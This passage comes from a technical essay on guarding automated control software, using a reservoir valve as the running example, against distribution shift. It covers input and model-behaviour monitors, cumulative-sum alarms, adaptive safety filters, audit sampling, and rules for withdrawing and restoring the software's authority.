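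Retraining on new records can make this worse. After the software has run the valve for a year, the latest records contain mainly the settings that it usually chooses. If the company drops the older records, the support shrinks towards those settings, and no new data will contradict a wrong prediction about a setting that the software avoids.

An action can interfere with the measurement of harm. Bengio and colleagues compare a theory that predicts when harm occurs with one that predicts when the records will show harm. As long as the recording works, both theories fit the data equally well, so the ratio of their probabilities stays at its starting value. Suppose a wide opening can wash debris against the level gauge and make it read too low. Past records cannot distinguish the two theories, because the gauge has never failed. A guardrail that keeps both theories could block the first such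 opening, provided one of them counts damage to the gauge as harm.

### Do real changes leave the inputs undisturbed?

An obvious objection to the proof is that Solozobov changed outcomes and left every input exactly as it was, which real events seldom do. Lending Club's borrowers changed a great deal without any interference. One of the monitors measured how much the distribution of their features had moved since 2008, and its reading was at least twice the alarm level in every later year. A fire would change the reservoir's inputs too, because each day's water level depends partly on the previous day's run-off. High levels would become more common after the first few storms.

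Monitoring inputs is worthwhile, but a small change in their distribution can raise the gate's refusal rate only slightly. Let *v* be the largest difference between the probabilities that the old and new input distributions give to any event. Exceeding the gate's threshold is one such event, so a gate that refused a share *α* of nights before the change will refuse at most *α* + *v* after it. If a fire changes the inputs by *v* = 0.03, a gate that used to refuse 5% of nights will refuse at most 8%, even though nearly every storm forecast may now be wrong. A test that uses *n* independent nights and has a false-alarm rate of *α* can detect the change with probability at most *α* + *nv*. So although the gate must decide each night, a monitor that compares a whole season with earlier ones may notice a change that no single night reveals.

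On the first stormy night after the fire, the water level is still ordinary when the software chooses the setting. It becomes unusual only once the water has risen, which is too late to affect that choice.

Frequent harmless alarms weaken the objection further. From 2012 onwards, all four of Solozobov's monitors were above their alarm levels every year, with or without artificial changes to the outcomes. Solozobov used a single model from 2008 throughout as a stress test, and a lender that retrained regularly would see fewer alarms. But an alarm that sounds every year cannot show when borrowers with the same features began to default more often. Nguyen and colleagues had the same problem on a smaller scale. On the bank-marketing data, their monitor raised an alarm at least 98% of the time, though accuracy fell by only 4.4 points. An operator who receives many such alarms will probably raise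 the threshold, which makes a harmful change easier to miss.

The published tests cannot show how often harmful changes leave the inputs unchanged. Nguyen and colleagues chose real datasets in which the inputs were known to differ, and their monitor is not meant to detect changes in the outcome rule alone. The objection that most real changes disturb some input may well be right, but the disturbance could still be too small or come too late for a gate to stop the first bad decision.

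### Measuring the missing variable

The better answer is to measure whatever changed. Let *b* be 1 if the slopes are burnt and 0 if they are not. The relation that the predictor learned is an average over both conditions:

*p*(*y*|*x*) = *p*(*y*|*x*, *b* = 0) × *p*(*b* = 0|*x*) + *p*(*y*|*x*, *b* = 1) × *p*(*b* = 1|*x*).

Before the fire, *b* was always 0, and 8 mm of rain on moderately moist soil raised the water by 30 cm. Afterwards *b* is always 1, and the same rain raises it by 110 cm. Once *b* is an input, the only change is in how often each condition occurs, while the two separate relations stay the same. The concept shift has therefore become a covariate shift, which the simplest range check detects because the records contain no hour with *b* = 1.

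A predictor can learn nothing from a variable that never varied in the records, so an engineer who chooses inputs by how much they improve the forecast would leave *b* out. But the variable is valuable to a gate, because any departure from its one recorded value is a reason to refuse. The company should therefore choose the gate's inputs separately from the predictor's and ask what would have to stay the same for the old records to remain valid. The answers might include the ground cover upstream, the condition of the outlet and the power station's release policy.

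The gate should also use these variables directly. If the company feeds *b* into the predictor and calculates the OOD score from the predictor's internal features, training may discard *b*, as the maze model discarded the block.

Each new variable brings some false refusals, because measurements such as a satellite estimate of ground cover vary with the seasons and with cloud. A yes-or-no record of fire also doesn't distinguish slopes that burnt last week from slopes that burnt two years ago. Both have *b* = 1, but by the second year grass may have slowed the run-off again. If the company collects storm records in the first winter and then lets the software act again, the relation for *b* = 1 will keep changing as the vegetation recovers. The proof then applies to the longer list of inputs as it did to the shorter one.

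Adding variables therefore protects only against changes that somebody has thought of. To detect other changes, the company has to compare each forecast with the level that follows. It can do this after 24 hours, whereas Solozobov's lenders wait 12 to 36 months to learn whether a borrower has defaulted. Even so, by the first comparison after a fire, the valve has already been at the wrong setting for a stormy night.

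## Testing the gates and checking them against outcomes

The company won't see the water level until the next day, too late to prevent the first bad night, so it should test as much as it can before the software controls the valve. It should write the test plan first, including what counts as a pass, because people who already know the results can usually find some measure on which the gates did well. Hodge and colleagues add that testers independent of the development team must verify the model before deployment.

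### A test before release

The test should score the predictor and its gates together by counting false acceptances and false refusals. An error should count as harmful only if it would lead to a bad valve setting. For example, a 25 cm error might not be harmful when the reservoir is half empty.

Suppose the company holds out 400 storm nights, and the predictor makes a harmful error on 40 of them. The gates block action on 24 of those 40 nights and on 90 of the other 360, so they let through 16 harmful errors and block a quarter of the useful actions. The error rate among accepted nights is 16 in 286, or 5.6%, compared with 10% without gates. The company should also compare the gates with blocking the same number of nights at random, which would stop about 11 of the 40 errors, about 13 fewer than the gates stop.

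The company should hold out whole kinds of change as well as single storms. If it tunes the gates on some snowy nights and tests them on others, it learns only whether they detect snow. It could instead tune them without any cloudbursts and test them on cloudbursts, then do the same for snow and for sensor faults. The worst of these results is a safer guide than the average to how the gates will perform on an unknown kind of change.

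Some of the planted changes should alter the outcomes but not the inputs. For example, the testers could keep each night's readings but increase the recorded rise in the water by half, as if the slopes had burnt. The gates will decide exactly as before, since no check on the inputs can detect such a change. The test still shows how many harmful settings get through and how many nights pass before a monitor that uses outcomes raises an alarm.

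Finally, the testers should check the log of individual decisions to confirm that each gate fires on cases nobody used to tune it. Xun's detector never fired on its new target cases, and the average results did not reveal this. The test should also include the motor, because a gate's correct refusal has no effect if the motor still moves the valve.

### Three monitors for a landing aircraft

Dario and colleagues scored a predictor and its monitors together in this way. Their predictor locates the runway in a picture taken during landing, and a later step can use that location to calculate the aircraft's position. They trained it on 6,410 synthetic images of 22 runways and tested it on 2,212 images of 79 other runways. They never put images of the same runway in both the training and validation sets, because such images resemble each other.

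They compared three monitors:

- The operating-conditions monitor checks whether the aircraft's position and angles lie within the specified approach path.
- The input monitor measures the picture's brightness, saturation, entropy and amount of edges, and refuses if any of the four is extreme compared with the training images.
- The model-behaviour monitor is a version of Outside-the-Box, with boxes drawn only around the features of correct detections.

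The table gives percentages of all test images, except in the last column, which follows from the published figures.

| Monitors | Errors refused | Errors passed | Correct outputs refused | Error rate among accepted images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 20.2% | 0% | 20.2% |
| Operating conditions | 4.6% | 15.6% | 15.9% | 19.6% |
| Input | 4.1% | 16.1% | 15.0% | 19.9% |
| Model behaviour | 4.0% | 16.2% | 6.6% | 18.1% |
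| Operating conditions and model behaviour | 7.4% | 12.7% | 20.3% | 17.6% |
| All three | 9.7% | 10.5% | 31.1% | 17.7% |

Together, the three monitors stop about half the errors, which Dario and colleagues emphasise as a sign that they complement each other. But the monitors also refuse 41% of the images, and the error rate among the images they accept is only slightly lower. The input monitor refuses 19.1% of the images and stops errors in 4.1% of all images, compared with 3.9% for random refusals at the same rate. The model-behaviour monitor stops almost twice as many errors as chance. When the input monitor is added to the other two, another 13% of the images are refused, but the error rate among those that remain doesn't fall.

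The input monitor seems to perform much better on damaged images. Dario and colleagues applied five kinds of damage at three strengths, and the table shows four of the fifteen combinations. The percentages in the table are shares of the errors or of the correct outputs.

| Damage | Errors stopped by the input monitor | Correct outputs refused by the input monitor | Errors stopped by the model-behaviour monitor |
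|---|---|---|---|
| Medium noise | 100% | 100% | 6% |
| Strong brightness | 100% | 100% | 34% |
| Strong fog | 96% | 94% | 27% |
| Medium frosted blur | 16% | 22% | 16% |

The input monitor stops the errors in noisy or very bright images by refusing every one of those images, which may be acceptable if such images are rare. Under frosted blur, it misses most errors and is more likely to refuse a correct output than a wrong one. A team that tested only noise and brightness would have missed this failure. The model-behaviour monitor is the best single choice on ordinary images but stops few errors on noisy ones.

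Dario and colleagues conclude that the monitors refuse too many images for safety-critical use. Their evidence comes from synthetic pictures and one small network, and all the damage they planted was in the inputs. The monitors might do better under other conditions, but a designer would need a joint test like this one to find out.

### Adding up forecast errors

Once the software controls the valve, the company can check its forecasts against the outcomes. A single bad forecast may be bad luck, while a series of slightly low ones may indicate a real change. The cumulative-sum rule adds up such small errors. Let *e*<sub>*t*</sub> be the standardised error of forecast *t*, which is the actual level minus the forecast, divided by the usual standard deviation of that difference. Starting from *S*<sub>0</sub> = 0, the company calculates

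*S*<sub>*t*</sub> = max(0, *S*<sub>*t*−1</sub> + *e*<sub>*t*</sub> − *k*)

and raises an alarm when *S*<sub>*t*</sub> reaches *h*. The allowance *k* makes the sum drift downwards while the forecasts are sound, and the maximum keeps it from falling below zero, so a good year cannot build up credit against later errors.

Suppose storm forecast errors average zero with a standard deviation of 10 cm, and the company chooses *k* = 0.5 and *h* = 5. If the water ends 14, 2 and 21 cm above the forecast in three successive storms, the errors are 1.4, 0.2 and 2.1 standard deviations, and the sum goes to 0.9, then 0.6, then 2.2.

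Suppose a change upstream raises the average error by one standard deviation, or 10 cm. Each reading then adds 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 on average, so the sum takes about 5/0.5 = 10 readings to reach the alarm. During that time, each storm has about a 16% chance of ending more than 20 cm above its forecast, compared with 2% before. The chance of this happening at least once in ten independent readings is 82%, so harm may be done before the alarm. A larger change is quicker to detect. If a fire makes the forecast 80 cm too low, the first error is 8 standard deviations and the alarm comes after one storm.

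These readings must be informative. A fire hardly affects the water level on a dry night, so a dry night subtracts 0.5 on average and cancels what a storm has added. The company should therefore keep a separate sum for storms and take only one reading per storm. With 15 storms a winter, collecting ten readings takes most of the season.

The company can shorten the delay by accepting more false alarms. If the errors are independent and follow a bell curve, *h* = 5 gives a false alarm about once in 930 readings, or once in 62 years at this reservoir. With *h* = 3, false alarms come about once in 120 readings, or once in eight years, and the same 10 cm change takes about six storms to detect. Getting the warning four storms earlier is worth one false alarm in eight years.

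Cobb and Van Looveren (2022), in *Towards Practicable Sequential Shift Detectors*, find that designers often set such alarms badly. A common method takes a threshold meant for a single test and applies it repeatedly to overlapping data. In their experiments, this produced false-alarm rates orders of magnitude below the stated limit. A detector that rarely raises false alarms is also slower to raise true ones. They propose setting the threshold from the false-alarm rate the user will accept.

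### Faster alarms in traffic

Researchers have tested such rules on software that predicts where nearby vehicles will go. The outcomes arrive within seconds, so a monitor gets many more readings than one at a reservoir. Guo and Su (2025), in *Adaptive Multi-Modal Out-of-Distribution Detection for Trajectory Prediction in Autonomous Vehicles*, used two predictors and three sets of real driving data. They found that errors alternate between a low and a high level even when nothing is wrong, because some traffic is harder to predict. Between 6% and 42% of the errors were at the high level, depending on the predictor and the place.

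A single threshold suits neither level, so their detector first judges which level each error belongs to and then keeps a separate sum and threshold for each. Their sum is a general form of the rule above:

*S*<sub>*t*</sub> = max(0, *S*<sub>*t*−1</sub> + log(*g*(*e*<sub>*t*</sub>)/*f*(*e*<sub>*t*</sub>))),

where *f* is the density of errors before the change and *g* the density afterwards. If the errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 and the average rises from 0 to 1, the logarithm equals *e*<sub>*t*</sub> − 0.5, which explains the choice of *k* = 0.5.

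In practice nobody knows *g* beforehand. The detector took 8.2 time steps to detect a change when given *g* in full, 9.1 when given only its average and spread, and 12.4 when given only an assumed minimum rise in errors. The false-alarm rate stayed near 3.5% throughout. In simulations where the error level tended to persist before switching, separate sums cut the delay from 18.7 steps to 11.2, but they hardly helped when the level never switched.

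The method infers the level from the error itself, so it can attribute a large error to difficult traffic when something has really changed. The water company can avoid this by using the rain gauge to separate storms from dry weather.

Guo and Su (2026), in *Latent Dynamics-Aware OOD Monitoring for Trajectory Prediction with Provable Guarantees*, also use the order of the errors. Their newer detector compares pairs of consecutive errors with the pairs expected under normal conditions and adds up the differences. It can detect when errors begin to switch levels more often, even if each error looks ordinary. They report detection delays 15–35% shorter than the best earlier detector's at similar false-alarm rates.

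To test their detector, Guo and Su moved recorded vehicle paths by about half a metre, in lanes about 3.5 metres wide. The predictors' average error rose by about 148%, from 1.17 to 2.89 metres, so a change that leaves a scene looking normal can still make a forecast much worse. The false-alarm rates are harder to judge because Guo and Su compare several detection delays at a mean time to false alarm of "about 2" without giving a unit. If this is a power of ten, as in their earlier paper, the detector raises a false alarm about every 100 steps, which would be a nuisance in a car.

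In both studies the changes were artificial distortions with a known starting point. The delays also leave out the time until the predicted movement happens, and the error is unknown before then.

### A safety margin that grows with the errors

Software can respond to observed errors before they are large enough to raise an alarm. In *When World Models Lie*, Cao and Bansal (2026) built a filter for robots that becomes more cautious as its model's recent predictions get worse. At each step, the filter measures the distance between the scene the model predicted and the scene it infers from the cameras. It uses these errors to set a radius around the next prediction. It then searches that radius for the least safe scene and replaces the proposed action if that scene is too dangerous.

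The radius depends on a number *α*<sub>*t*</sub>, and a lower value gives a larger radius. After each step, the filter updates it by

*α*<sub>*t*+1</sub> = *α*<sub>*t*</sub> + *λ*(*α* − miss<sub>*t*</sub>),

where *α* is the share of errors allowed to exceed the radius, *λ* is the speed of adjustment, and miss<sub>*t*</sub> is 1 if the latest error exceeded the radius and 0 otherwise. With *α* = 0.2 and *λ* = 0.05, a miss lowers *α*<sub>*t*</sub> by 0.04 and any other step raises it by 0.01. A cap on the radius, which Cao and Bansal set from calibration runs, keeps the filter from considering absurd scenes.

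One test of the new filter used a simulated car that had been trained without slippery ground and then met a slippery patch that made it go 1.5 times as fast. The filter of Seo and colleagues, which relies on disagreement between several models, let the car crash. Its models had all learned from normal ground, so on the patch they agreed and were all wrong. The observed error rose as soon as the car reached the patch, and the new filter steered the car away from the obstacle.

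A real robot arm then had to throw a tomato from a dustpan into a bin. When the researchers fed the model outdated camera images, the new filter rescued twice as many failing throws as the best of the other filters. But in a simulated task with a mismatched model, Seo and colleagues' filter had the fewest failures, though it often stalled the robot.

Cao and Bansal state that their filter reacts to errors and gives no formal guarantee of safety. Their theorem limits only how often the error exceeds the radius, and the limit is loose. With the settings for the simulated arm, the error may exceed the radius in up to 30% of steps in the long run, and in up to 47% of steps in a run of 100. The theorem also assumes that new runs resemble the calibration runs, which may not be true once the filter starts replacing actions.

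The water company could apply the same idea by adding the largest shortfall of the last ten storms to each forecast. If that shortfall was 35 cm, a forecast of 60 cm below the top of the dam would count as 25 cm below. The margin is easy to calculate without a theory of what has changed, but it cannot grow until the first forecast has failed.

### Outcomes that nobody sees

All these monitors depend on outcomes, and a gate affects which outcomes the company sees. Suppose that over 1,000 nights the gates accept 900, and the software chooses badly on 9 of them. On the other 100 nights an engineer takes over, and the software would have chosen badly on 30. The company sees only the 1% error rate from the accepted nights. If it loosens the gates because of this record, it lets in nights on which the software chooses badly 30% of the time.

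Some of the unseen outcomes would also have been good. If the software would have done well on most of the nights when the gates blocked it, the gates are too strict, but the record can't show this. A lender has the same problem because it never learns whether the applicants it rejected would have repaid.

The reservoir is an easier case because the water reaches some level whatever happens. After a refusal, the company can rerun the predictor with the setting that the engineer used and compare that forecast with the actual level. This tests the process model on the nights when the gates refused, but it does not test the software's proposed setting. To test that, a hydrologist has to work out the inflow from the recorded levels and estimate what the proposed setting would have done.

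Such estimates take time, so the company can make them for a random sample of nights. Engineers who picked the nights would tend to choose ones that already look suspicious. Suppose the company audits one accepted night in 20 and one refused night in two, and finds 1 bad choice among the 45 accepted nights it audits and 15 among the 50 refused ones. Each audited accepted night represents 20 nights and each refused one represents two, so the estimate is 1 × 20 + 15 × 2 = 50 bad choices per 1,000 nights, or 5%. Dividing the 16 bad choices by the 95 audited nights would give 17%, which is too high because the audit samples refused nights more heavily.

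Where a mistake would do little harm, the company could also let the software act on a few nights chosen at random from those when the gates would block it. The company should not do this when the water is high.

An audit also needs a measurement that the predictor does not use as an input. The level gauge supplies one of the predictor's inputs and later measures the outcome. If it starts to read 20 cm too low, the forecast and the later reading can both be 20 cm too low, so the forecast error appears to be zero. A second gauge of a different type, or a camera pointed at a painted scale on the dam, would reveal the error.

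### How many audits are enough

If the true error rate is *p*, the chance that *n* independent, randomly chosen actions contain no error is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. To put the rate below 2% with 95% confidence, the company needs a sample so large that a rate of 2% would produce a clean result at most 5% of the time:

0.98<sup>*n*</sup> ≤ 0.05, so *n* ≥ log 0.05/log 0.98 = 148.3.

The company therefore needs 149 audited actions without an error, the same number as for the held-out records. To allow for one error, it needs 236. It has to fix the number beforehand, because extending the sample until the result looks good would bias the test towards passing.

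The figure applies to the mix of nights in the sample. If 140 of the 149 audited nights were dry, it mostly describes dry weather. An equivalent figure for storms would require audits of 149 stormy nights, which would take ten years at 15 storms a winter.

The result also stops applying when the process changes. Suppose the company has audited 100 actions before a fire and 49 afterwards, all without an error. Only the 49 are evidence about the burnt valley, and they put the error rate there below about 6%. If nobody knows about the fire, the company will combine all 149 audits and wrongly conclude that the rate is below about 2%.

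### Narrowing, withdrawing and restoring authority

An alarm is useful only if someone has decided how to respond to it. Hodge and colleagues recommend preparing a strategy before deployment for responding immediately to an alert, assessing its impact and correcting the cause. The rules for the valve might be as follows.

| Event | The software's authority | Condition for restoring it |
|---|---|---|
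| The water ends more than 20 cm above a forecast that moved the valve | Narrowed to settings between 5% and 20% | An engineer explains the miss in writing, and the next five storm forecasts are sound |
| The cumulative sum reaches *h* | Withdrawn | The company finds the cause and repeats the release test |
| Two level gauges disagree by more than 10 cm | Withdrawn | A technician repairs the faulty gauge, and the company rechecks the forecasts that used it |
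| Somebody reports a fire, felling or work on the outlet | Withdrawn | The company has new records and a new threshold for the changed conditions |

After the predictor's authority is withdrawn, the valve follows the fallback table of water levels, and an engineer decides on anything more. Any engineer on duty should be able to withdraw authority at once, without proof that something is wrong. Restoring it should require a written decision by the people who may change the threshold, because a mistaken restoration could flood the town, while a mistaken withdrawal leads to some night calls. The cumulative sum should also stay at its alarm level until somebody has investigated, because a few quiet storms could otherwise lower it while the cause remained.

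*The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* (Finlayson et al., 2021) describes a case at the University of Michigan's hospital, which used a commercial model to warn staff when a patient might have sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The hospital switched the model off in April 2020 because it was raising spurious alerts. The COVID-19 pandemic had changed who was in hospital and how fever was related to bacterial sepsis.

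The hospital could act quickly because a committee was responsible for the model and because the fault produced too many alerts, which staff notice. If the change had made the model miss cases instead, staff would have had less reason to suspect it, and only a comparison with later diagnoses would have revealed the problem. It also helped that the model only warned people. If it had ordered antibiotics by itself, fewer people would have been in a position to see that its warnings no longer made sense.

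The US FDA's current guidance on medical devices that use AI, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), recommends that manufacturers set the rules for planned changes in advance, in a written plan. The plan describes the intended changes, explains how the manufacturer will develop, validate and introduce them, and assesses their impact. The FDA reviews the plan as part of the application to market the device, and the manufacturer can then make the planned changes without a new application for each. According to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices*, this exemption holds for an approved device only if the device remains safe and effective. *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025) explains that other changes can still require a new submission.

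RAPS's *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* reports research on devices from 2023 to 2025 in which most manufacturers had no predetermined change control plan (PCCP).

The water company could divide changes in the same way. Its plan might allow it to retrain the predictor on each winter's storms and recalculate the threshold by the same rule, provided the new version passes the release test. Raising the software's limit from 40% to 60% would fall outside the plan and need a new decision, because it would expose people downstream to a new risk. A change control plan covers changes the manufacturer makes to the device, but it does not enable the device to detect a fire or a pandemic, so the company still needs its own rules for withdrawal.

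According to Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input For Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026), the FDA asked in an August 2026 discussion paper whether it should accept more uncertainty about generative AI devices before release in exchange for more monitoring afterwards. This is easier to defend where outcomes are known quickly and mistakes can be reversed. If a monitor needs data from ten storms or ten patients to detect a fault, the fault can cause harm in all of those cases before it is found.

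The company can limit the loss from a withdrawal by restoring the software's authority in stages. In the first stage, the software only forecasts the result of each setting the engineer chooses, and the company compares the forecasts with what the water does. If 29 storms pass without a serious miss, which takes about two winters, the company can be 95% confident that the rate of serious misses in storms is below 10%. That may be enough to let the software use settings between 5% and 20% again, where a mistake mostly loses the company some water. It is not enough for settings up to 40% when the reservoir is nearly full, and the engineer may have to keep control of those for many years.
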